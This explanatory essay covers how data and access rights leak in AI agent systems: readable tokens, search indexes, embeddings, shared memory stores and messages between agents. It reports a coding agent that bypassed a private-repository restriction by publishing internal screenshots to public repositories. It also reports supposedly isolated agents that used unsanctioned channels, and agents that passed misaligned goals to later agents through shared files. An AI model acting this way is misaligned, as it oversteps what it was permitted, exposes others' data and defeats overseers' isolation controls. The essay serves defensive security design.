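The usual tests don't detect this kind of indirect access. Suppose the graph has no take or grant edges, and Baker's only connection to Charlie is a shared folder that Charlie writes to and Baker reads from. Then can·share is false for Baker and the database, even though Baker will be able to open the database as soon as Charlie puts the wrong file in the folder.

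An analyst can repair the graph by treating a read right over anything that holds a token as a take right too. This isn't enough when tokens travel through other agents, because moving data can then create rights, and those rights can open new paths for data. The analyst has to add the rights that newly reachable tokens give, look for paths again, and repeat until nothing changes, rather than making all the changes of rights first.

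Bishop observes that a capability can travel along far fewer paths than ordinary information can. This advantage disappears when the capability is a readable string, such as a token, because it can then be sent anywhere text can.

### What delegated credentials limit

Developers can reduce the damage by giving agents weaker tokens. A scoped token allows only certain operations or resources, such as reading one folder. An attenuated token is a narrower version of another token. A holder can pass the narrower version to a sub-agent for part of a job.

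Zhou and Zhang describe several such schemes. One issues tokens whose scopes match the meaning of the task, another ties delegated authority to particular calls through signed credentials, and a third, CAPMAS, uses tokens called Macaroons. Anyone who holds a Macaroon can add a restriction to it but can't remove one, because each restriction changes the cryptographic signature that the service checks. Zhou and Zhang point out that a language model may choose the original scope, and the cryptography guarantees only that later delegation won't widen it. The signature will be valid even if the model chooses too broad a scope.

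Under the grant rule of 1979, a subject could already grant only rights that it held, and could choose to grant just some of them. Attenuation enforces the same limit for tokens that are strings. It can also break a path for data by leaving out a right that the path needs, such as Charlie's right to write to the shared folder. But a token that lets Charlie read File 3 and nothing else in payroll doesn't keep File 3 out of the folder.

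The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Its authorisation specification builds on OAuth 2.1, a framework for issuing access tokens on the web. According to Zhou and Zhang, the MCP specification and the similar Agent-to-Agent protocol standardise how endpoints prove their identity, and they provide coarse-grained scopes, whereas the research schemes tie permissions to particular operations. A coarse scope might let an agent read a company's documents without specifying whether it may share them with another agent.

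Another approach is to keep tokens away from agents. In MiniScope, an intermediary makes the requests, and the agent never sees a reusable credential. In SUDP, the user approves a standard description of an operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out only that operation. These designs restore the condition that the old capability systems relied on. An agent can't leak a token that was never in its context, though it can still leak the results of its requests.

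The basic model also gives an administrator no way to withdraw someone else's rights, because the remove rule lets a subject give up only its own. Current systems support revocation. When a user withdraws a permission, MiniScope cancels the session tokens that depend on it. VERA records delegations as a graph and can revoke a single edge. An agent that several others share then keeps its access as long as another valid path of authorisation leads to it. This is useful when one project ends and another still needs the agent, but an administrator who wants to cut the agent off has to find every path.

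If Baker has found Charlie's payroll token, revoking the token will stop Baker from opening the database again. It won't necessarily stop a request Baker has already submitted, because the service carrying out the request must cooperate to cancel it. As with any revoked right, Baker also keeps the salary data it has already read.

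## Do the restrictions on a document apply to its copies?

A document's restrictions usually don't apply to its copies unless someone has arranged it. When Charlie puts the salary list in the shared folder, the copy gets the folder's permissions, and nothing in the folder shows that the text came from File 3.

A copy may be inaccurate, incomplete or out of date, as Bishop and Snyder noted. It may also have different permissions from the original.

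Out-of-date copies can cause errors even when the data aren't secret. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test on 17 programming examples in which language models received only old snippets of code. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 15 outputs that didn't fit the current code, and gpt-4.1-mini wrote 13. Old copies can also expose secrets. A salary list from March with two rows missing still reveals most people's pay, so anyone guarding the list has to worry mainly about the copy's permissions.

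### How a search index copies documents

Agent systems make copies of data during ordinary work. A cache keeps the results of earlier requests so the system needn't repeat them, and logs often record what each tool returned. Agents write notes and summaries, and they take screenshots to check their work. A developer may also fine-tune a model on company records. This further training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to fit the records.

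The most systematic copying is probably done by search indexes, which agents use for retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, software looks up relevant text and adds it to the model's context before the model answers:

1. An indexing service splits each document into passages.
2. An embedding model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
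3. The service stores the embeddings in a database, usually together with the passages.
4. When an agent asks a question, the same model computes the question's embedding, and the database finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to it.
5. The software puts those passages in the agent's context.

If the index includes File 3, Baker can learn the salaries by asking about pay, without opening the file. On a protection graph, the indexing service is a subject that reads File 3 and writes to the index, much like the synchronisation service C.

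*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that an index over many code repositories gathers in one place the material that separate permissions were meant to keep apart. It recommends a simple test, running the same query under two identities with different access and comparing the results. In simulations of agents' memory stores, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) found forbidden items in 82% of the 100,000 contexts assembled without permission checks.

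### Stored permissions and live checks

An index can store each document's permissions alongside its passages. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) describes filtering by such stored permissions as common practice. It works like this:

1. When the indexing service copies a passage, it also copies the source's list of permitted readers.
2. Baker's question arrives together with Baker's identity.
3. The database searches only the passages whose stored list includes Baker.
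4. The closest of these go into Baker's context.

Alternatively, the retrieval software can check the source's current permissions every time:

1. When the indexing service copies a passage, it records which document the passage came from.
2. The database finds the passages closest to Baker's question, whoever may read them.
3. The software asks the system that holds the originals whether Baker may read each of those documents now.
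4. It discards the passages that Baker may not read and puts the rest in Baker's context.

Stored permissions are faster to check and work even when the source system is offline, but they are only as current as the last refresh. Live checks are current, but they add a request for every document found, and the designer has to decide what happens if the source system doesn't respond. For payroll, the software should presumably deny access in that case. A designer can combine the two by using the stored list to narrow the search and a live check on the few passages that remain.

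The live check described above happens after the search, which some researchers consider risky. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect retrieval systems, cites a 2026 study by Namboothiri in which fetching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of basic queries. In other studies the survey cites, enforcing permissions inside the database eliminated leaks between customers sharing a system.

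However, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* also tested filtering after retrieval, and no forbidden item reached the model. Filtering at this stage therefore doesn't leak data if the software removes every forbidden passage before the model receives anything. It can still make answers worse. If the search returns ten passages and Baker isn't allowed to read any of them, Baker gets nothing, even if the eleventh was relevant and permitted.

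### Revoked on Tuesday, refreshed on Friday

Suppose Baker schedules meetings about an office move and has permission to read the plan for it. The indexing service refreshes the index every Friday. On Tuesday, the administrator notices that the plan also names people who will lose their jobs, and removes Baker's permission.

| Day | Event | With stored permissions | With live checks |
|---|---|---|---|
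| Previous Friday | The service indexes the plan | Baker can retrieve it | Baker can retrieve it |
| Tuesday | The administrator revokes Baker's access | The index still lists Baker as a reader | The source system now refuses Baker |
| Wednesday | Baker asks about the move | Passages from the plan enter Baker's context | Baker gets nothing from the plan |
| Friday | The service refreshes the index | The index no longer lists Baker | Nothing changes for Baker |

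With stored permissions, Baker can keep reading the plan for three days after losing the right to do so. This can do harm even though Baker could have read the same text on Monday, because it may not have done so. The administrator may have acted on Tuesday because they hoped it hadn't.

Friday's refresh doesn't remove what Baker retrieved on Wednesday, which may still be in its context, its notes or a log. Zhou and Zhang also warn that a cached result can remain available after access to its source has ended. Caching can undermine live checks too. If the cache stores answers by question alone, Baker might ask who is moving to the second floor and receive the answer that the system prepared for Charlie, without any check on whether Baker may read the plan. The cache therefore needs its own record of who may receive each answer.

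Refreshing the index more often shortens the delay. *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026) describes an index that checked for new records every two seconds and added them after 0.9 seconds on average and 2.0 seconds at most. These figures cover new records, not revoked permissions. Revoking a right may leave a document's text and modification date unchanged, so an indexing service that looks only for edited documents could miss the revocation. An administrator should test revocation separately by removing a right and then running a query.

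A copy can remain available after its source is restricted, as happened with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The security company Lasso (2025) found the contents of one of its own private GitHub repositories (stores for a project's code and files) in Copilot's answers. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had indexed and cached the pages. Lasso then extracted more than 20,000 repositories that had since been made private or deleted but were still available this way, and counted over 16,000 affected organisations. The material included more than 300 private tokens, keys and other secrets, some of which gave access to company systems.

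Making a repository private changed the permissions on GitHub but not on Bing's copy. Lasso notified Microsoft in November 2024. According to Lasso's account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Microsoft classed the problem as low severity and considered the caching acceptable, but removed the links to cached pages within two weeks. In January 2025, Microsoft restricted public access to the cache. Organisations whose keys were in the cache still had to replace those keys, since anyone could have copied them by then.

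### Screenshots in public repositories

Stored permissions and live checks both require a record of where a copy came from. Screenshots usually have no such record, and coding agents published many of them in 2026.

*PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the security company Glow, describes more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public GitHub repositories. The images came from developers at more than 300 organisations. The cases Glow investigated began when a developer asked an agent to show reviewers that a visual change worked. GitHub's image upload for code reviews was available only in a web browser, and the agents used a command line, so they looked for another way to show the images.

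Glow reproduced the behaviour on a version of the game Minesweeper, using the coding agent Claude Code with the Opus 5 model. The agent reasoned that images in the private repository would appear broken to reviewers, because GitHub fetches images for these pages anonymously. It then created a public repository and put the screenshots there. The restriction on the private repository had worked as intended, but the agent treated it as a technical obstacle. As in the mailbox case, no attacker was involved, and the agent had permission for each step.

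An agent at a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees published screenshots of a billing screen that showed a utility company's records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill (reusable instructions) within a week and used it to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

These copies were hard for security teams to find. In 93% of cases, images were in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the company's GitHub account. Glow also warns that scanners read only text, so a search for a customer's name would miss it in a screenshot.

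Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026), a Japanese press report, adds that Glow has not disclosed how it found or counted the images, or whether outsiders downloaded them. The total therefore depends on Glow's own account, although the lab test makes the explanation credible. On 1 September, GitHub added a way to attach files from the command line, which removes the original obstacle, but an agent that can read a screen and create public files can still publish what is on the screen. Preventing this requires a check when the agent publishes, ideally one based on labels that stay attached to the data.

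### Is an embedding a copy?

No one can read an embedding by looking at it. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, describe a common assumption that embeddings therefore protect privacy and that an organisation that stores only embeddings no longer holds the text.

Researchers have been undermining this assumption for years. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) traces the work back to Song and Raghunathan, who recovered the words of a text from its embedding but not their order. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues then recovered whole passages. In their strongest setting, they reconstructed 92% of 32-token inputs exactly.

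The vec2text method reconstructs a text from its embedding. One model makes a first guess at the text. The program then computes the embedding of this guess, and another model revises the guess using the difference between the two embeddings. The program repeats the comparison and revision until the guess's embedding stops getting closer to the original embedding.

Elaasar and Lopes used vec2text on two commercial embedding models and an older open one. They tested five kinds of text, with 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long, and let vec2text make up to five corrections. The table gives the percentage of texts it recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

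| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | mistral-embed (Mistral) | GTR-base (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

These rates are much lower than 92%, but the texts and settings were different, so the difference doesn't show that newer embeddings are safer. The highest figure also needs some caution because the health-related texts were questions people might put to a chatbot, not patient records. Many may have followed patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", and a model could complete some of these without using the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes ran no comparison without the real embedding, so nobody can tell how much such guessing contributed.

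They also didn't measure how often the reconstructions got names and numbers right, which matters most for a salary list. A reconstruction that gives someone's pay as 58,000 instead of 52,000 is close in wording but reveals the wrong salary. But anyone who can use the embedding model can check guesses, as with the door code. An attacker who knows the exact wording of a short passage apart from the salary can compute an embedding for each plausible figure and see which one matches the stored one. This gets much harder for longer passages with several unknown details.

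The attacker needs the stored embeddings and, in Elaasar and Lopes's version, access to the embedding model that produced them. Training the attack on text-embedding-3-small took them about 62 hours on five graphics processors. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes newer methods that don't need to query the target model directly.

Some defences add noise to the embeddings. Another defence multiplies them by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains that this has no effect in practice, because an attacker can rescale each embedding to a standard length.

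It seems best to treat an embedding as an imperfect copy of its source text. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored embeddings access controls and retention policies that suit that text. This takes little extra work where the index keeps passages and embeddings together. The greater risk is that someone sends the embeddings alone to an outside service or a backup, believing that they contain no text.

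### Records in a model's weights

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on all its personnel records, and every agent uses that model. The weights are an unreliable copy of the records, because the model may be able to repeat one record word for word and another not at all. They are also very difficult to restrict, because training has spread whatever the model learned from File 3 across numbers that it also uses for other things. An index, by contrast, holds File 3 as separate passages, each of which can have its own list of readers.

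*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from general abilities without making the model worse. Leaving the salaries out of Baker's prompt doesn't help either, because it removes nothing from the weights (*No More, No Less*, 2026). A separate model for each user would solve the problem but cost too much.

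Researchers have therefore looked for ways to build permissions into the model. One approach, described in *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman et al., 2025), is to train separate adapters on data with different permissions. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that software can load alongside a shared model. For example, the software would load a payroll adapter for Charlie but not for Baker.

If Charlie later loses access to payroll, the software can stop loading the adapter on Charlie's next request. Withdrawing a single record from everyone in the payroll group is harder, because the adapter was trained on that record and someone has to retrain the adapter without it. The approach also works better for a few large groups than for thousands of documents with different readers, because each combination of readers may need its own adapter.

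*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a model that holds both public and private abilities in one set of weights. A secret key rearranges a small part of the weights to unlock the private knowledge or ability, and the model behaves like the public version without it. In tests on small models of 180 million and 650 million parameters, neither knowing up to 90% of the key nor training the public version on related private data recovered what the key protected. The paper calls for larger tests and stronger attacks. Like any readable token, the key can also be used by anyone who can read it.

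Other designs change what the model computes for each request. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control* adjusts the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it produces while processing text) to match the user's permissions. The models in *No More, No Less* restrict which internal computations a request can use. Both leave the original weights unchanged, so they protect the records only while the operator controls the software that runs the model. Someone who obtained the weights could run them without the restrictions.

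A company whose permissions change often would do better to keep restricted records out of training and let agents retrieve them when needed. It can then revoke access to one document without retraining a model.

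## How does shared storage carry data from one agent to another?

Besides retrieving documents that people wrote, many agents keep notes on their own past work in a memory store and search it during later tasks. Several agents often share one store so that each can use what the others have learned. Such a store works like the mailbox in the post rule, except that software automatically saves notes from Charlie's conversations, without anyone having to ask Charlie.

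*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes how shared storage could leak information within a research group. An assistant learns which methods one scientist prefers for crystallography experiments and saves them in a shared "playbook", which may hint at unpublished work. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the assistant summarises the playbook and reveals those hints. The assistant had saved whatever would improve its later work and had no way to tell what was safe to share.

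That example is hypothetical, but Lum and Zhang (2026) report in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* that Yang and colleagues (2026) showed data can leak between users through benign interactions alone. A shared store therefore needs access checks even if every user is honest.

### One salary's route through a memory store

Suppose the payroll manager tells Charlie in a chat that Dana's pay goes up to 58,000 in November. A week later, someone asks Baker to arrange Dana's annual review. The salary can reach Baker in four steps:

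1. Extraction: after the chat, a language model picks out what seems worth keeping and writes the note "Dana's salary rises to 58,000 in November".
2. Writing: the memory service records the note's owner and perhaps who may read it, compares it with existing notes to avoid duplicates, and stores it with its embedding.
3. Retrieval: Baker's request mentions Dana, so the service's search ranks the note among the closest matches.
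4. Insertion: the software puts the note into Baker's context along with the request.

If nothing stops the search in step 3, Baker knows the salary from step 2 onwards, by the earlier definition, because it could retrieve the note at any time. The software can check permission at each step, and each check can fail in a different way.

| Step | Possible check | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
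| Extraction | Leave out private facts or keep them separate | The model doesn't recognise a fact as private |
| Writing | Record who may read the note | The label is wrong, missing or too coarse |
| Retrieval | Search only notes that the requester may read | The service has the wrong identity for the requester, or ignores it |
| Insertion | Remove forbidden notes before the model receives them | A note combines several sources, and nothing shows which part came from where |

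One working safeguard may be enough to stop data leaking between users. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues that traced such leaks to searches of a pooled store. In experiments with synthetic users, any one of three safeguards could block the leak: separate stores, a filter on each note's owner, or an ownership check on the search results.

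These checks depend on identifying the user behind each request. Lum and Zhang found that their agents had no consistent way to do this. When software used the agent's own identifier instead, users' data got mixed up as soon as several trials ran at once. They moved user identification to the kernel, the central software that runs the agents. The kernel uses the identifier attached to the request if there is one, and otherwise falls back on the most recent session and other records. The fallback looks risky on a busy system, where the most recent session may belong to another user.

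Once the user is identified, Lum and Zhang's kernel lets an agent see only notes that it owns or that are marked as shared. The kernel treats a note as private if its mark is missing or malformed. In 450 trials with every note set to private, no agent saw another's notes. Lum and Zhang acknowledge that this protection depends on identifying the user correctly.

Identifying a requester correctly doesn't limit how much data they can take. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, restricts every search to the notes stored under one agent's identifier. Someone who can search under that identifier, or manipulate the agent's prompt so that it searches on their behalf, can extract everything the agent has stored. Each search returns at most 1,000 notes, but the design doesn't limit the number of searches. It does log them, so an administrator could discover the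 theft afterwards.

### Where the list of readers comes from

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives users private and shared tiers of notes. Every note carries its provenance, a permanent record of the agents that contributed to it and the resources they used. When someone requests a note, the system compares this record with the current permissions between users, agents and resources. If Charlie had taken Dana's salary from the payroll database, a user without access to that database wouldn't get the note containing it. The system can also redact part of a note and release the rest.

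The check uses current permissions, so revoking a right also affects notes written long before. But a note on something the payroll manager typed into a chat has no database in its provenance, so there are no database permissions to check. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) points out that the system also depends on its permission records being correct.

Liu takes the readers from the conversation itself. Everyone present when the agent learned a fact forms the fact's audience, and the fact may enter a later context only if everyone in the new conversation belongs to that audience. With V(C) for the people in the current conversation C and Aud(F) for the audience of fact F, the condition is:

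`V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)`

Suppose an assistant works for Olga and also talks to Bob and Alice. A fact from a private chat between Olga and Bob has the audience {Olga, Bob}. The assistant can't use it in a group chat with Alice, because she isn't in that audience. A fact from the group chat has the audience {Olga, Bob, Alice}, so the assistant can use it when it talks to Olga and Bob alone. Removing people from a conversation never reduces what the assistant may use. Olga belongs to every audience, so she can get every fact when she is alone with the assistant.

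A simpler system that tags each fact with a user's name can't distinguish what Bob said in confidence from what he told the whole group, because it would tag both "Bob".

If the software can't tell who is present, Liu's rule treats everyone as present, so only public facts get through. The rule also limits who planted text can reach. If Bob slips an instruction into the store during a private chat, it can later reach only Olga and Bob, though it may still mislead Olga.

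In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context, and in all 16 cases designed to trigger the public-only fallback, the software used it. Liu notes that the result holds by construction, because the rule tests set membership and doesn't depend on a model. The scenarios therefore test the program but provide little evidence of whether the rule suits real work.

Limiting each note to the people present when it was made would often be too strict. If Olga tells Bob and Alice separately about a party, the assistant can't mention the party when all three are together, because neither note has both guests in its audience. Liu accepts this because the system would have to judge the content of notes to work out that both guests already know, and that could introduce leaks. In an office, the assistant also couldn't share old payroll notes with a new payroll manager, who wasn't present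 at those conversations. Liu's system can't check summaries fact by fact, so it shows those that combine facts from several audiences only to the owner.

In *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026), a language model labels each note as private, readable only by its owner, or public, readable by every user. The prompt lists team meetings and deadlines as signs of a public note, and health or financial data as signs of a private one. The search index then enforces the label, so another user's private notes never appear among the search candidates.

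In a test of five models on 672 simulated interactions with 93 users, the best, GPT-5.4, chose the right label 96.0% of the time on average, and the weakest 89.5%. The index enforces whatever label the model chooses, so if the model wrongly marks Dana's raise public, every user can retrieve it. The accuracy figures also count the opposite mistake, marking a public note private, which leaks nothing.

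AIM has no label for a group such as the payroll team. Johnson and colleagues suggest adding narrower groups in future. That would help, but choosing the right label would be harder for the model than choosing between public and private.

Separating private material before writing notes can also reduce labelling mistakes. In *Who Remembers What?* (2026), Wang, Unal and colleagues describe MIXUA, which splits the record of each task into a reusable part and a protected part. Different writers process the two parts. Notes from the protected part can go only into their owner's memory, however the writer classifies them.

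Wang, Unal and colleagues planted private facts about synthetic users in the folders where agents did programming and spreadsheet tasks. One took the form of a half-completed loan application with a neutral file name. Three of MIXUA's four variants never put a planted fact where other users could read it, in about 18,000 probes each. The fourth did so four times, in about 0.02% of probes. Agents using MIXUA had a pass rate up to 16 percentage points higher than agents without memory. The gain was about 4 points when notes were private to each pair of user and agent.

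These leak rates are very low, but the agents opened a planted file in only 11% to 26% of attempts, so many of the facts had little chance to leak. Users' preferences about documents spread more often, appearing in another user's memory in 0.9% to 4.8% of probes. The researchers say the low rates don't justify running shared memory without access control and a privacy review. That seems right, particularly since there is no list of real private facts to search for.

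### A service that identified the caller and ignored it

Good labels don't help if part of the software never reads them. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found this fault in MemClaw, a commercial memory service they built. MemClaw divides a customer's agents into fleets and gives each agent a trust level. Agents at level 1 aren't supposed to read other fleets' notes, while agents at level 2 may.

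On 30 May 2026, a level-1 agent requested another fleet's note from MemClaw by its identifier and received it. MemClaw had correctly identified the agent, but the code that handled these requests discarded that information and checked only whether the note belonged to the same customer. This kind of flaw is known as a confused deputy. Margalit and colleagues had first suspected that the login keys didn't carry enough information about the caller.

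Until the fix, a note's identifier worked much like the readable tokens described earlier. Any of the same customer's agents that came across it, perhaps in a message or a log, could use it to read the note.

The company fixed the fault the next day. In a new test, level-1 agents got none of the 36 notes they requested from other fleets, and level-2 agents got all 36. MemClaw now answers a forbidden request with "not found", as Liu's system does, so the refusal doesn't reveal that the note exists.

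MemClaw's search had a filter for fleets, but it worked only partly. In 72 of 164 searches for a secret outside the searching agent's scope, MemClaw returned the secret. In a separate test with other notes, none of 80 searches from other fleets succeeded.

The paper also reports that all 164 direct requests for such secrets succeeded. This isn't a violation by itself, because the requests used a key meant to open everything the customer stores. The level-1 test is better evidence, although it was small and nobody can repeat it on the live service since the fix.

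An administrator should test every route to a note, including search, direct requests and any export function, because a correct result from one is weak evidence that the others work correctly.

### How well do shared assistants keep secrets?

*GateMem* (2026) tests whether an assistant can serve many people from one memory without telling them each other's secrets. It has 91 simulated episodes set in medical care, offices, education and households, with an average of 223 turns and 13 people per episode. At 2,218 checkpoints, someone asks the assistant a question. About a third of the questions are legitimate. In another third, the person asks for information they aren't allowed to have, and in the rest, the person tries to recover something that a user asked the assistant to delete.

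The assistant receives the requester's identity and the relevant policy. But people also change permissions and request deletions in ordinary conversation, so the software has no ready-made list to check.

The table shows results with GPT-5.4 in two settings. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of legitimate questions that the assistant answered correctly and completely. The other figures are failure rates on access and deletion.

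| What the model receives | Medical: useful / access / deletion | Office: useful / access / deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 91.4 / 10.4 / 2.3 | 89.6 / 33.9 / 4.5 |
| Turns found by search | 64.8 / 25.0 / 7.9 | 74.0 / 29.8 / 9.5 |
| Turns found by search that uses identity and policy | 37.1 / 10.9 / 4.0 | 76.0 / 19.9 / 6.3 |
| Notes from Mem0, a memory system | 38.1 / 28.1 / 5.6 | 40.3 / 16.4 / 14.4 |

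No method did well on all three measures. Adding identity and policy to the search cut access failures by a third in the office setting and slightly raised usefulness. In the medical setting, it cut access failures by more than half, but over a third of the useful answers were lost.

Giving the model the whole history usually produced the best overall score. This is consistent with Liu's advice to keep forbidden facts out of the context, because GateMem scores what the assistant discloses, not what it knows. By the definition of knowing used here, an assistant with the whole history knows every secret in it, and whether it discloses them depends entirely on the model. With the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite in the office setting, the same method failed on 69.0% of access questions and 64.9% of deletion questions. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may do better, but one instruction planted in an email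 could still make them disclose facts that a filter would have kept out of the context.

The failure rates also include some answers that leaked nothing. GateMem counts a failure if the assistant gives the wrong kind of response, for example by refusing a question about deleted data when it should have said that it had no memory of the data.

Indirect questions caused many of the failures in the medical episodes, and direct requests for secrets weren't the main problem. In one episode, a family member asks whether a chart is for a dermatology patient or for a sexually transmitted infection. One memory system, A-Mem, classed its reply as redacted, but the reply still linked the patient to the infection chart.

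### What deletion leaves behind

An assistant can also reveal deleted information by answering a yes-or-no question. In one GateMem checkpoint, the requester asks whether a deleted instruction was to ask for a certain house manager after 6 PM. If the assistant says yes, the requester recovers the instruction, even though the assistant didn't volunteer it.

GateMem tests only what the assistant reveals after a deletion. The data may still be in a database, an index, a cache or a summary. In *memorywire*'s example database, searches skip notes that have a deletion date, which suggests that deleting a note hides it without removing the text. If so, mistaken deletions are easier to undo, but anyone who can read the database directly can still read the note.

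Correcting a note doesn't remove the old version. When an agent stores a new value for a fact, MemClaw marks the earlier note as outdated. Margalit and colleagues could still fetch outdated notes by their identifiers. If an agent updates Dana's salary after a raise, both the old and new figures remain in the store.

An agent that reads a note can also repeat its contents in a new one. Suppose Baker reads about Dana's raise and writes its own note that the review should cover "the move to 58,000". Under AIM's rules, only the user who created a note may delete it, so the payroll manager can remove the original but not Baker's version.

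Provenance could help find these descendants. Margalit and colleagues stored 50 chains of four notes, with each note recording which one it came from, and MemClaw traced every chain from its last note to its first. Deletion requires tracing from the first note to everything based on it, which the same records would allow. But their test program recorded every link itself, and if Baker restates the salary without recording its source, the chain ends there.

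### Stores that nobody meant as channels

Two agents can exchange data through anything that one can write to and the other can read, even if it has nothing to do with memory. Suppose two agents run code in separate containers, which are supposed to be isolated from each other, but both containers download software libraries from the same package service. If the service also accepts uploads, one agent could leave data there for the other to fetch.

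Such a service is as easy to leave off a protection graph as the synchronisation service C. To confirm that two agents are isolated, an administrator should therefore list every service that both can reach, including those that seem to be just infrastructure.

Agents sometimes find such channels on their own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had used the unsanctioned message board mentioned earlier. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security* describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents misaligned goals through their instructions. The agents could save those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the researchers switched off memory, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead. Removing an agent's memory therefore does little to isolate it if it can still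 write files that the next agent will read.

### Learning from a fast reply

A shared prompt cache can reveal something about another user's text without returning that text. When a language model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token. A provider can save these results and reuse them if another prompt starts with the same text, which makes the reply faster and cheaper. Gu and colleagues (2025) explain that if users share the cache, an unusually fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent the same text.

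The cache can only be used to test guesses, so it reveals the most when there are few possibilities. Someone who knows the standard wording of a payroll request, but not the salary in it, could in principle try different salaries and compare the reply times. They would need the exact text from the beginning of the prompt, and reply times also vary for other reasons, such as how busy the service is.

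Memory stores can leak data in the same way when they check for duplicates. Suppose Baker tries to save a note that Dana earns 58,000, and the service replies that it already has this note. Baker has confirmed the salary without reading the stored note. AIM avoids this by comparing a private note only with the same user's other private notes.

Providers can protect a prompt cache similarly by keeping each user's saved results separate, but they must then process the same text again for each user who sends it. They may prefer to separate caches by customer, which protects one company from another. But if Charlie and Baker work for the same company under one account, their prompts will still share a cache.

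## How often do cooperating agents pass on restricted data?

Agents that work together also pass data to each other in messages, especially when one delegates a task to another. Suppose the payroll manager asks Charlie to arrange Dana's annual review, and Charlie delegates the scheduling to Baker. Baker needs Dana's name, the length of the meeting and some possible dates. But Charlie's context also contains Dana's salary and her planned raise, and Charlie describes the task to Baker in its own words. Unless something stops it, Charlie may well ask Baker to book an hour "to discuss Dana's move to 58,000".

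*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a similar case from an audit of healthcare workflows. A scheduling agent gave the user a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent, so checking only the confirmation would have missed the leak.

Both agents belonged to the same system, so it isn't obvious that this was a leak. One way to decide is to use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting, which depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. A doctor may properly send a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Similarly, Charlie may discuss Dana's salary with the payroll manager, but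 has no good reason to mention it to an agent that only has to find a date.

### Messages and final answers

El Yagoubi and colleagues turn this idea into a simpler and stricter test, which counts any sensitive data the task doesn't need as a leak. Their benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gives the agents 29 sensitive fields, such as diagnoses or account numbers, but the task requires only three. Two experts rated every field, and the researchers allowed a field only if both experts thought the task definitely or probably required it.

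The researchers ran each scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. After excluding 21 failed runs, they had 4,979 pairs to compare. The table shows how often at least one unnecessary field appeared in each place.

| Where the field appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer from a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer from two agents | 27.2% |
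| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |

Final answers exposed less of the restricted data when two agents worked together than when one worked alone. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that dividing the work may have helped, but acknowledge that the coordinator also received more structured instructions, which could explain the difference.

In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, a message or the shared memory contained a leak but the final answer did not. These runs were about three in five of those that leaked anywhere, and checking only final answers would miss them. The paper says such a check misses 41.7% of violations, which is too low because 41.7% is a share of all runs, including those without a leak.

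Two of the five models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini), and the others were Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of them leaked more in messages between agents than in final answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rates, at 28.1% for messages and 3.3% for final answers. GPT-4o's rates were 76.8% and 17.2%, and Mistral Large leaked in 96.2% of message exchanges. Developers may have trained the models to be careful with users without preparing them for conversations with other agents. All five models date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

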